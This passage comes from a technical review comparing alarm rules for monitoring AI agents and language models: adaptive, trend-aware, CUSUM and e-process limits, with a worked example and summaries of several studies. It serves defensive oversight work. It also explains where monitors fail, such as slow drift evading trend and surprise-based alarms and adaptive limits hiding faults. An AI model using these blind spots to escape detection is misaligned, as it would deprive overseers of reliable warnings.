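*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports the same effect in a system that answers multiple-choice questions. The limit determines which options the system keeps as possible answers, and an error means leaving out the right one. When a harmful change in the data roughly quadrupled the error rate under a fixed limit, the rate under an adaptive limit stayed close to its 10% target. The adaptive limit worked as intended, but an operator who looked only at the error rate would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

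The missing information is in the limit. Adding up the updates shows that, over any period, the number of alarms in excess of the target equals the change in the limit divided by η. An operator should therefore record the limit as well as the alarms, and could ask for a review if the limit goes above, say, 0.45. That would catch the fault in (b), but it would also bring back a fixed limit.

### Learning from labelled alerts

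A person who looks into an alert can often tell a harmless change from a fault, and a monitor can adapt to that judgement instead of to the raw scores. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a plugin for Claude Code that works this way. It compares each prompt from the user with two lists of short sentences, one describing good working habits and the other describing mistakes, such as putting a secret key directly into a file. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus its similarity to the three closest bad ones. A low score triggers an alert. (The score therefore concerns what the user asks for, and only indirectly what the agent does.)

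The user can label each alert as true or false. For every false alert, the plugin multiplies the weight of the bad sentence that triggered it by 0.7, and for every true one by 1.1, keeping the weight between 0.05 and 2. It also adds the prompts from false alerts to the good list and those from true alerts to the bad list. The limit stays the same while the score changes. It takes four true alerts to make up for one false alert, so a sentence that is right three times out of four slowly loses weight. This reduces noise but could also weaken a useful warning.

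Before the plugin accepts an update, it runs the old and new versions on a test set of 100 prompts, half of them good and half bad. It accepts the new version only if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks any change in between as marginal. The test set gives the monitor a reference outside its recent scores. If a user kept labelling real problems as false alerts, the test could block the resulting update, provided the test prompts covered that kind of problem.

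The check is fairly weak, because with 50 good and 50 bad prompts, an AUROC improvement of 0.005 means ranking only about 13 more of the 2,500 pairs correctly. Wang wrote the test prompts by hand and had already added ten examples based on misclassified test prompts to the bad list, which helped raise the AUROC on the test set to 0.92. The abstract gives 0.83 for separate prompts from real sessions, although the main text describes those results as still to come. Wang tried the labelling process only on artificial alerts and has not measured at scale whether users will label real ones.

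Some false alarms can be removed without an adaptive limit. In Wang's own sessions, many occurred because the plugin mistook automatic system notices for user prompts, and a simple filter removed an estimated 80% of the false alerts.

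## The case for a limit that reacts to the rate of change

Suppose two agents both have a deviation score of 0.30. The first agent's score has stayed there for fifty steps, while the second's has risen by 0.01 at each of the last ten. If serious damage becomes likely at 0.45, the first agent may never reach that level, but the second will reach it in 15 steps at its current rate. Ignoring noise, a fixed limit of 0.35 raises an alarm after five of those steps, which leaves ten. If an operator needs twelve steps to read the alarm and stop the agent, the alarm comes two steps too late. A moving baseline with λ = 0.25 does worse. It trails the second agent's rising score by only 0.03, far below the gap limit of 0.12, so it raises no alarm.

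A limit that accounts for the rise could raise the alarm now. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish alarms that come before a failure begins from those that come once it is under way. Only the first kind leaves time to prevent the failure.

### The score-plus-slope rule

The monitor fits a straight line to the last w scores by least squares and takes its slope, b_t, as the current rate of change per step. It then projects the score h steps ahead and raises an alarm when

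S_t + h · b_t > T.

Moving the slope to the other side gives the same rule as a limit that falls when the score is rising:

S_t > T − h · b_t.

With T = 0.35 and h = 10, the second agent's slope of 0.01 lowers its limit to 0.25, so its score of 0.30 raises an alarm. The first agent's slope is zero, so its limit stays at 0.35 and its score raises no alarm.

A falling score raises the limit, which can prevent an alarm while the agent is still behaving strangely. For example, if a score of 0.38 is falling by 0.005 per step, the limit is 0.40 and there is no alarm. An operator can avoid this by counting negative slopes as zero. A monitor can also treat the level and the trend separately, as the one in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) does by tracking whether accumulated deviation is still increasing.

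The look-ahead h should roughly match the time needed to respond. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, counts an alarm as timely if it comes at or before the "recoverability horizon", the last point at which an intervention could still rescue the attempt. If people take ten steps to respond, an alarm three steps before that point is of little use.

But a longer look-ahead can't help before the score has started to respond to the problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests whether predictors can separate failed runs from successful runs of the same task, so that they get no credit for recognising hard tasks. It finds that they mostly can't do this early in a run. In one set of runs, predictions of a strong model's failures were no better than chance at every depth the study tested, with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.504. In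 another set, with 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The score-plus-slope rule therefore has the least signal to use when the agent is capable.

### What the slope costs in noise

The slope is an estimate, and multiplying it by h multiplies its error too. If the scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of a slope fitted to w of them is

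12σ² / (w(w² − 1)).

With w = 10, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.11σ, which seems small until a look-ahead of ten steps turns it into 1.1σ. The newest score also counts twice, once on its own and once in the fitted line, so the two errors tend to point the same way. The variance of the whole statistic is

σ² · (1 + 12h / (w(w + 1)) + 12h² / (w(w² − 1))).

For w = h = 10, the three terms are 1, 1.09 and 1.21. Their sum is 3.30, so the standard deviation is about 1.82σ.

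If the operator leaves T at three standard deviations of the score, a healthy agent now exceeds it on about one step in 20, compared with one in 741 for the score alone. Neighbouring values share nine of their ten scores, so the alarms cluster, and the operator would see fewer separate episodes than that rate suggests. To restore the rate of one step in 741, the operator has to raise T to about 5.45 standard deviations above the healthy mean.

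The higher limit offsets much of the benefit. If the score rises by r per step, the projection adds 10r, but the limit is 2.45σ higher, so the rule gains time only if r is greater than about 0.25σ per step. Even then, for these values of w and h, the expected statistic reaches its limit at most two steps before the expected score would reach a plain three-sigma limit, however steep the rise.

Longer windows reduce the noise quickly, because the variance of the slope falls with the cube of w:

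| Window w, with h = 10 | Standard deviation of the slope | Standard deviation of score plus slope | T for one false alarm in 741 steps | Slowest rise per step that gains time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110σ | 1.82σ | 5.45σ | 0.25σ |
| 20 | 0.039σ | 1.20σ | 3.60σ | 0.06σ |
| 40 | 0.014σ | 1.04σ | 3.13σ | 0.01σ |

But a longer window takes longer to fill with scores from after the change, and until it does, the older, flat scores keep the slope low. With a 40-step window, a rise of 0.5σ per step brings the expected statistic to its limit at the sixth step, when the score alone would have reached three sigma. Many runs end before they fill such a window, and most of the failed runs Dubey examined ended too soon after the onset for even a ten-step slope to respond properly.

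### Slow rises and the lag of a long window

In problem (c) of the worked example, the expected score rises by 0.002 per step, or 0.04σ, which is too slow for a ten-step window. A 40-step window helps a little, since its expected statistic reaches its limit after about 68 steps, whereas the expected score takes 75 steps to reach 0.35.

However, a monitor that keeps 40 scores could simply average them. The average of 40 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.16σ. In problem (c), the average reaches its own three-sigma limit after 31 steps, less than half as many as the trend-aware rule needs.

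The average needs fewer points than the fitted slope to detect the drift because it uses the operator's knowledge that the healthy mean is 0.20, and the slope does not. If the monitor could start its window exactly when the drift begins, the slope in (c) would need about 41 points to differ from zero by three standard deviations, since that is the smallest w for which w(w² − 1) exceeds 12 × 9 / 0.04². A plain average would need about 28 points to differ from the known mean by three standard deviations.

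Real drifts may be shallower still. In the simulations of *From Admission to Invariants*, an agent whose delegation pattern drifted took 336 steps to reach a deviation of 0.20. Drifts in its tools and its context took 794 and 802 steps, so the average rise across the three was 0.0002 to 0.0006 per step. With the noise of the worked example, detecting a slope that shallow at three standard deviations would take between 90 and 165 points. A trend alarm is therefore a poor tool for catching slow drift, although people often want it for that purpose.

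### The worked example under a trend-aware limit

Take w = h = 10 and T = 0.473, which gives the same false-alarm rate per step as a fixed limit of 0.35.

| Chance of an alarm at the given step | Fixed limit 0.35 | Score plus slope, T = 0.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy agent, any step | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| (a) Small shift, 5th affected step | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| (a) Small shift, 10th step and later | 2.3% | 0.7% |
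| (b) Large jump, 1st affected step | 98% | 89% |
| (b) Large jump, 10th step and later | 98% | 40% |
| (c) Slow rise, 10th step | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| (c) Slow rise, 37th step | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| (c) Slow rise, 75th step | 50% | 13% |

After the small shift in (a), the window briefly contains both old and new scores, so the slope is positive. From the second affected step to the eighth, an alarm is more likely than under the fixed limit. Once all ten scores come from after the shift, the expected slope is zero again, and the monitor has a higher limit than it would otherwise have. Alarms then occur about once every 140 steps, compared with once every 44 under the fixed limit.

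With the trend-aware limit, the monitor almost always catches the jump in (b) within two steps. From the tenth step on, however, it raises an alarm on only two steps in five, because the faulty mean of 0.45 is below the raised limit of 0.473. A moving baseline does worse, as it stops raising alarms almost entirely, but the operator would still do better to keep the fixed limit at 0.35 alongside the trend-aware one. Running both rules roughly doubles the false alarms, or somewhat less where they fire on the same steps.

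For the slow rise in (c), the trend-aware limit is no better at step 10 and gets increasingly worse after about step 12. The expected statistic doesn't reach T until about step 126.

### Where the slope still helps

A slope is most useful when the score rises steeply compared with its noise. If the noise in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same rise of 0.002 per step would be 0.2σ. With a 20-step window and a ten-step look-ahead, the expected trend statistic would reach its limit at the twelfth step, and the expected score would reach a three-sigma limit at the fifteenth. Anything that makes the score less noisy, such as a better judge model, therefore makes the trend more useful too.

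The stronger reason to use a slope is that the operator may not know the healthy level. A new agent may have no clean runs, or an update may have moved its scores to a level no one has measured. The operator then has no baseline to compare a plain average with. An alarm on the slope alone still works, because adding a constant to every score leaves the slope the same.

A limit on the slope can cause a false alarm after a harmless update. If the update raises the mean from 0.20 to 0.30, a slope fitted to 41 points climbs to about 5.5 standard deviations above zero while the window contains scores from before and after the update, then returns to zero. An operator who knows when the update happened can prevent the false alarm by starting a new window.

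### Evidence from drones

Two studies of drones are the best measured examples of early warning here, although neither tests the score-plus-slope rule.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, simulated a four-rotor drone running PX4, a common flight-control program. Their monitor predicts the drone's next state from a simple model of its motion and measures how far the actual state is from that prediction. They degraded the flights gradually, either by adding a slowly growing error to the motion sensors or by delaying control updates at irregular intervals. On average, the alarm came 6.8 seconds before visible instability with the sensor error and 5.1 seconds before it with the delays. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 healthy runs.

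The monitor's formal rule doesn't measure the rate of change, although the paper describes the monitor as reacting to a steady increase. The rule averages the prediction errors over a sliding window and compares the average with a limit 2.5 standard deviations above the healthy mean. With the reported mean of 0.016 and standard deviation of 0.006, that limit is fixed at 0.031. The result therefore supports a fixed limit on a smoothed score at least as much as it supports watching the trend. Twenty runs without an alarm are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14% per run, at 95% confidence.

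van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, used real drones and a different kind of signal. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a phenomenon called critical slowing down. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and the same series shifted by one measurement. This can happen while the average performance still looks normal.

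The researchers trimmed the tip of one propeller blade by 10% or 15% and flew 247 autonomous flights with damaged and undamaged drones. At 30% damage, this drone could no longer fly stably. They recorded the rotor speeds 500 times per second, or reduced them to that rate, subtracted the short-term trend and computed the autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds. They then took the median for each rotor and flight. The chance that a random median from a damaged flight exceeded one from an undamaged flight was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. Another 120 flights with a human pilot and a more tolerant controller showed the same kind of increase, up to 55% damage.

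A probability of 0.76 is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.76. If the values in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a limit that allowed 5% false alarms would catch only about a quarter of the medians from flights with 15% damage. Van Beers and colleagues didn't set an alarm limit or run the calculation in real time. They also note that the indicator needs a healthy reference and doesn't show the operator how far away loss of control is.

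It's unclear whether this carries over to AI agents. A drone's recovery can slow down because its controller keeps pulling it back towards a target, but a coding agent may have no comparable equilibrium. The agent's scores can also become more correlated for a harmless reason, such as an unusual path through the task.

### Evidence from language models

Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, proposes an alarm on the rate of change alone. A classifier sorts a model's responses into five categories of behaviour, and the score is the entropy of the resulting shares,

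S = −Σ p_g ln p_g,

which is zero when all responses fall into one category and 1.61 nats when they are spread evenly over five. An alarm is due when S rises by more than 0.001 nats per step. In simulated interactions, base models drifted by about 0.013 nats per step, and instruction-tuned models by 0.001 or less.

The numbers behind this apparently wide margin are hard to reconcile. The estimates for the tuned models have a standard deviation of 0.001 across 20 trials, as large as the limit. In a case study of a conversational AI, the base model's entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions. Fadli presents this as significant drift, but the rise averages 0.0007 nats per step and would not reach the default limit.

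A more serious problem is that the published algorithm can raise frequent false alarms on a stable model. It draws 50 responses to each new prompt, computes S, and raises an alarm if S differs from the previous value by more than 0.001 in either direction. Suppose a stable model puts 97.5% of its responses in one category and the rest in another, which gives an entropy of 0.12, the average for the tuned models. The counts in two successive samples of 50 would differ about 73% of the time, raising an alarm each time. Every alarm also triggers retraining, and Fadli gives no false-alarm rate for the algorithm.

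Fitting a slope could fix this. In the same example, sampling alone gives each entropy value a standard deviation of about 0.08 nats. The slope of a line fitted to 100 successive values would have a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so a limit of 0.001 would be reasonable. The algorithm lists a window of 100 interactions among its inputs but never uses it.

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a five-batch simulation that tracked the share of requests a permission system escalated or denied. An alarm on the fall in that share fired at batch 2, while an alarm on its level fired at batch 5.

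*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tested several triggers on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent fixing software bugs. The monitor keeps a "frustration" score between 0 and 1, which rises with events such as errors. With actions a second apart, a trigger based on the score's level, with a threshold of 0.7, fired a median of 18 times per run. A trigger that fired only when the score crossed 0.7 from below, and reset once it fell under 0.5, fired once.

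The triggers on the rate of change did less well. One, based on how much a sum of five negative emotions changed over a window, mostly avoided constant alarms. Another, based on acceleration, never fired, because Modgil had fixed its limit in advance at 0.3 and single events changed the score by only 0.05 to 0.2. Limits on slopes and accelerations are harder to guess than limits on levels, and this one needed calibration on real runs. None of the triggers matched the points where people thought someone should intervene, but they could be compared with only one labelled run, and the annotators in Modgil's earlier work had agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

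### A controller with its rate-of-change term switched off

Engineers have long used rates of change in feedback controllers. A PID controller computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, with a separate gain for each. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a PID controller to reduce unsupported statements by language models. A classifier estimates the risk at each token, and when the risk is too high, the controller increases the model's attention to the source text. The gains are 0.8 for the current error, 0.2 for the accumulated error and 0.0 for the rate of change.

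With those settings, the system reduced the rate of unsupported statements by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, so it worked without the third term. This is only weak evidence against using a trend, because Sahay and colleagues list no test that varies that gain. Their classifier also receives trends, since its inputs include, for each of the model's attention heads, the difference between the last and first values in windows of 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Training can give such a difference a small weight when it is mostly noise, whereas the score-plus-slope rule always gives the slope the weight h.

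### Training the score to anticipate

De Negri and colleagues take this idea further by training the score itself to rise before a failure. They study repetition loops, in which a language model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. They train probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the loop begins. They use a fixed alarm limit, set on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm.

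On Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three models tested, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. On the third, Mistral 7B, it came after the loop had started. The probes also flagged many tokens well before the 256-token window, so they may partly be detecting responses that are likely to fail at some point, not just imminent loops. That is still useful for stopping a response early.

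AUROC is a poor guide to how much warning a rule gives. De Negri and colleagues also scored a rule that fires only when a response reaches its maximum length. Its AUROC was almost perfect, because every looping response gets that far, but it can never give advance warning. An operator who wants time to act therefore has to measure lead time directly, on runs where someone has marked when the failure began.

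## The case for accumulating evidence against a fixed bound

None of the limits so far detects the small lasting shift in problem (a) quickly. A fixed limit of 0.35 takes 44 steps on average, and the moving baseline and the trend-aware limit mostly do worse. Each affected score is only about one standard deviation too high, and single scores in a healthy run are often that high. But the average of ten healthy scores has less than a 0.1% chance of being that high, so adding up scores gives much stronger evidence of a shift than checking each one separately.

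Statisticians usually keep the bound fixed and compare it with a statistic computed from all the scores so far, rather than a single score. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this approach for deployed models. The article is a position piece without experiments, but factories have long used the best-known statistic of this kind, the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954.

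### The CUSUM, step by step

At each step, the monitor updates a running sum C:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + S(t) − μ − k).

Here S(t) is the new score, μ is the healthy mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a bound h. In the worked example, k is half a standard deviation, or 0.025, and h is five standard deviations, or 0.25. C therefore rises when a score is above 0.225 and falls when it is below, but never drops below zero.

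While the agent is healthy, the sum tends to fall by 0.025 per step, but the floor at zero keeps it near zero. After the shift in (a), it tends to rise by 0.025 per step, so it reaches 0.25 in about ten steps. Without the floor, a long healthy period would build up a large negative sum, which a later fault would first have to cancel.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a quality-control textbook, gives an example of 15 measurements from a process whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No single measurement passes a three-sigma limit. The CUSUM rises from 0.14 standard deviations before the shift to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 and 5.9 after it, and raises an alarm at the fifth measurement after the shift. The point where the CUSUM was last zero gives a rough estimate of when the shift began, which could help an operator choose a point to roll back to. In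 this example the CUSUM was last zero at the first measurement, so the estimate is six measurements too early.

The textbook gives an average delay of 10.4 steps for detecting a shift of one standard deviation. For a chart that watches for both rises and falls, it gives 465 steps between false alarms. A monitor that watches only for rises has half as many false alarms, or one every 930 steps.

| | Fixed limit 0.35 | CUSUM, bound 5σ | Fixed limit 0.40 | CUSUM, bound 8.5σ |
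|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per false alarm | 741 | 930 | about 31,600 | about 31,500 |
| Chance of a false alarm in 200 steps | 24% | 19% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| (a) Average delay, in steps | 44 | 10 | 741 | 17 |
| (b) Average delay, in steps | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| (c) Median delay, in steps | 37 | 28 or less | 62 | 33 or less |

The advantage on (a) grows as the operator demands fewer false alarms. The figures for the 8.5σ bound come from a standard approximation. In (c), the sum does not tend to rise until the drift exceeds the allowance, after about 12 steps. Ignoring noise, the sum would pass the 5σ bound at step 28, and with noise an alarm is more likely than not by then.

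On the large jump in (b), the CUSUM is slightly slower, because one score often isn't enough to push the sum past its bound. The textbook notes that operators often run a CUSUM and a fixed limit together for this reason. In the example, the pair would raise a false alarm about every 400 steps and catch (a) in ten steps or fewer and (b) almost immediately. The textbook also describes starting the sum at half the bound after a restart, in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the delay for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 steps to 6.4, and the two-sided chart's false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one every 430 steps.

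The allowance determines which shift the monitor detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting it to half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect. For that shift, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

The choice of half the shift comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the scores are if something is wrong, divided by how probable they are if the agent is healthy. For a normal score and a shift of one standard deviation, each new score multiplies the ratio by

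exp((S(t) − μ)/σ − 0.5).

The exponent is the amount the CUSUM adds at each step, in standard deviations. A score of 0.30 multiplies the ratio by 4.5, and a score of 0.20 multiplies it by 0.61.

An e-process can use the same running ratio without the floor. It starts at 1, and while the agent is healthy its expected value is at most 1, no matter when the monitor stops. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. With α = 0.01, the alarm bound is 100. If a healthy agent's e-process reached 100 more than 1% of the time, stopping there would make its expected value greater than 1. So the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run is.

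Under shift (a), the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.5 per step on average. If the shift is present from the start, the logarithm takes ten or eleven steps to reach the alarm threshold of ln 100, or 4.6. But if the shift begins after 50 healthy steps, the logarithm has typically fallen to about −25 by then, and the alarm takes another 60 steps. The CUSUM's floor prevents this delay, but the operator then gets a guarantee on the average time between false alarms instead of on the chance of ever having one.

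If a run's maximum length is known, the operator can keep the 1% guarantee and avoid most of the delay by dividing the initial stake equally among several ratios, one starting at each possible step, and adding up the results. A 200-step run needs 200 ratios, so the one that starts with the shift has to grow by a factor of 20,000 instead of 100, which takes about 21 steps.

To compute the exact ratio, the operator has to know how scores behave in healthy and bad runs, including how each score depends on earlier ones. The guarantee holds only if the model of healthy runs is correct, while a wrong guess about bad runs makes the alarm slower.

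### Learning the ratio from finished runs

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio from runs labelled as successes or failures. A verifier model scores the run after each action. For each step number, they train a simple classifier that takes all the scores so far and predicts the probability g that the run will succeed. If π is the overall share of successful runs, the estimated ratio is

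M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

For example, if g is 0.2 and π is 0.6, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The factor of 1.5 removes the effect of how common success is.

Because M is only an estimate, the bound of 1/α no longer guarantees that false alarms stay within the target. With a slightly refined version of that bound, false alarms exceeded the target on four of six datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the bound by applying the clean-run procedure for a single score to the highest value of M from each of a set of successful runs. The resulting bound kept false alarms within the target on all six datasets, which covered mathematics and question answering. They monitored two agents that call tools and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step.

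On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the method was calibrated to allow false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. It caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of successful ones. The same calibration applied to the verifier's individual scores caught only 36% of failing runs, but raised false alarms on only 12% of successful ones. Because the actual false alarm rates differed, accumulation probably explains only part of the difference in failing runs caught.

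On the MATH dataset, with a 30% target, the method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Many of those alarms came after the very first action, before evidence could accumulate. Stopping flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, which is not worthwhile unless computation is very expensive. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also found that fixed limits raised alarms sooner than this method on mathematical solutions, using different models and a different measure of delay.

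### Accumulated surprise and repair

Dubey uses a CUSUM to accumulate the surprise score, the error in predicting the agent's next step. The monitor keeps separate sums for the text, the uncertainty of the output and the actions, and raises an alarm when the largest passes a bound. Averaging everything together would dilute a problem that affects only the uncertainty measurements. The separate sums seem to matter more than the prediction model, since a different network with the same sums did better than the original.

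Accumulating evidence helps more when more steps remain after a failure begins. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with one that checks each step separately, using 1,002 runs with planted failures. The accumulating monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained, 14 points more with four to eight, and 40 points more with nine or more. On the 771 failed runs from another project, it caught only 5% of failures. Among the 53 runs with at least nine steps remaining, it caught 51%, compared with 17% for the step-by-step monitor.

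Every surprise-based monitor tested missed slow changes of goal, although the main one caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes on four of five datasets. If each step is easy to predict from the previous few, surprise stays at its healthy level and a CUSUM has no excess to add up. A CUSUM needs a score that keeps rising, or stays high, as the agent moves away from its original goal.

Naturally occurring failures were also hard for the monitor to detect. Of 30 runs without planted faults, 11 failed. The monitor caught one of the three in which the agent invented a count, and its ranking did not separate failing runs from healthy ones. Seven of the failing runs stopped without an answer, and a simple check of the final step caught all seven.

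Simple checks did better than the monitor on tasks where they applied. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 new runs, the same checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. Another check, which tests whether a tool's result has a valid format, flagged 46% of runs with corrupted content and none of 1,825 healthy ones. An operator can write such checks only when a correct run has a known structure.

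Dubey then tested whether acting on an alarm could repair the run. The system rolled each of 55 failed runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and ran it again from there, three times for each kind of instruction:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
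| The details of the error, often including the correct total | 36% |

Of the five kinds of instruction tested, only naming the failed check produced an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and did not make any correct run fail. This is fairly good evidence for combining a rollback with a precise diagnosis, at least for small models on tasks with checkable totals. However, these repairs followed alarms from the simple checks, not from the CUSUM. In 25 other runs with planted faults, the monitor raised 21 alarms and the system attempted a repair after each, but retrying fixed only changes of goal, in four of five cases. When a tool was broken, running the step again produced the same bad result.

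### How much of the speed comes from accumulation

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) separates the effect of accumulating evidence from the effect of using a better score. The task is to detect the first token of an unsupported statement, using 33 measurements per token. Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained at least one such statement, and set each detector to raise about one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

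| Detector | Average delay among onsets caught, in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed limit | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Most of the improvement from 31 tokens to about 11 comes from a better score. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one accounts for 12.9 tokens of the improvement, and adding a CUSUM accounts for another 4.5. The recurrent network's use of context accounts for 1.9, which could be due to chance.

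The delays are also hard to compare, because the fastest detector caught the fewest onsets, and those may have been the easiest to detect. Counting each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the response raises the average delays to 56–66 tokens. Responses were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is already a lot for a user to put up with.

Accumulating the wrong quantity can be worse than not accumulating at all. A CUSUM that assumed the 33 measurements were independent and normally distributed took 41 tokens. Itkin also calculates a theoretical minimum delay of about

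ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms and D is the average evidence per token, measured as the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With γ = 100 and D estimated at 3.5, the result is 1.3 tokens. This is an approximation for very rare false alarms, not a strict minimum. In the worked example D is 0.5, and the formula gives 13.7 steps for a CUSUM that actually needs 10.4. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 is large, and Itkin attributes most of it to the learned score, which conveys only 0.78 units of evidence per token. Recalibrating it raised this to just 0.87.

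### An uncertain healthy mean

The most practical objection to a CUSUM is that the operator rarely knows the healthy mean exactly. A small error in the mean enters the sum at every step. If the true mean is half a standard deviation higher than the operator thinks, healthy scores no longer lower the sum on average, and false alarms come every 38 steps instead of every 930.

Estimating the mean from 30 independent healthy scores gives a typical error of 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 225 steps. The same error shortens the time between the fixed limit's false alarms only from 741 steps to about 410. The CUSUM is more sensitive to a small error because it is designed to detect small shifts. It has the same problem if the healthy level changes during a run.

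Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Their monitor compares each new observation with a calibration set from before any change, and they prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds as this set grows. In their experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough. This is plausible because such guarantees are loose. A CUSUM on the exact likelihood ratio with a bound of 5σ is guaranteed only 148 steps between false alarms, so even the 225 steps in the example would satisfy the guarantee. An unluckier set of 30 scores could still cause false alarms more often than the guarantee allows.

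### Correlated scores

The CUSUM figures in the example also assume independent scores. If neighbouring healthy scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is about three times as large as it would be with independent scores. By a rough calculation, the 5σ bound then produces a false alarm every few dozen steps. The correlation doesn't change a fixed limit's false-alarm rate per step. Correlations can be much stronger, as in Itkin's learned score, where the correlation between neighbouring tokens was 0.94.

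Xie accepts that interactions with a deployed model depend on one another, since users adapt to earlier responses and tools feed results back. Xie therefore proposes looking for a change in how the score behaves given its past. One way to do this is to predict each score from the previous ones and accumulate the prediction errors, but Dubey's results show that a slow drift can then become predictable and disappear from those errors.

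As with a fixed limit, calibrating on whole clean runs avoids the problem. Sadhuka and colleagues and Dubey both set their bounds this way.

### Many possible kinds of change

To use a CUSUM, an operator also has to specify what kind of change to detect. They can define one score for loops and another for risky tool calls, but the agent may fail in a way that affects neither score.

One reply is to run many sums at once, which adds less delay than one might expect. With m sums, false alarms are at most m times as frequent, and in the worked example raising each bound by ln(m) standard deviations compensates for this. Each extra standard deviation adds two steps to the delay on (a), so running three sums adds about two steps and running a hundred adds about nine.

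This doesn't help with a change nobody has thought of, so Zhou and colleagues let the monitor learn what to look for. Before each observation, it uses the earlier data to propose a function f that should be higher after the change than before it. The return r is the value of f on the new observation minus its average over the calibration set. The monitor then updates its evidence M, which starts at zero:

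M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + λr(t)).

The factor λ limits how much the monitor bets, and the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. In the limit of a large calibration set, the average time between false alarms is at least 1/α steps. The monitor can change f at any step, provided it chooses f before the new observation arrives and without using the calibration set. The reference for healthy behaviour stays fixed, so slow changes don't shift it the way they shift a moving baseline.

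In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. A language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the reviews, soon found one about atmosphere, and detected the change almost as fast as a monitor given the true difference. A fixed monitor with a hand-written description of the right topic was slow, apparently because its numerical representation captured the description poorly. In tests with bird photographs, the learned monitors again beat most of the fixed ones.

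The results are less informative about single agent runs, because the theory assumes independent observations and the tests used streams of separate documents and images. The method is better suited to monitoring a whole deployment. The third test did this with clinical notes that an AI system drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco. All the learned monitors detected a known model update sooner than the fixed ones did. The alarm was correct that the notes had changed, but many of the doctors said the update had improved them, so someone still had to decide whether the change was a problem.

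## What direct comparisons have found

In the worked example, the kind of limit that reacts soonest depends on the problem, even when false alarms are about equally frequent.

| Kind of limit | Average steps per false alarm | (a) Small lasting shift, average delay | (b) Large jump, average delay | (c) Slow rise, median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.35 | 741 | 44 | 1.0 | 37 |
| Moving baseline, λ = 0.25, gap limit 0.12 | about 725 | about 700 | about 1, with 1% missed | about 310 |
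| Trend-aware, ten-step window and look-ahead | 741 | about 130 | 1.1 | about 50 |
| CUSUM, bound 5σ | 930 | 10 | 1.7 | 28 or less |

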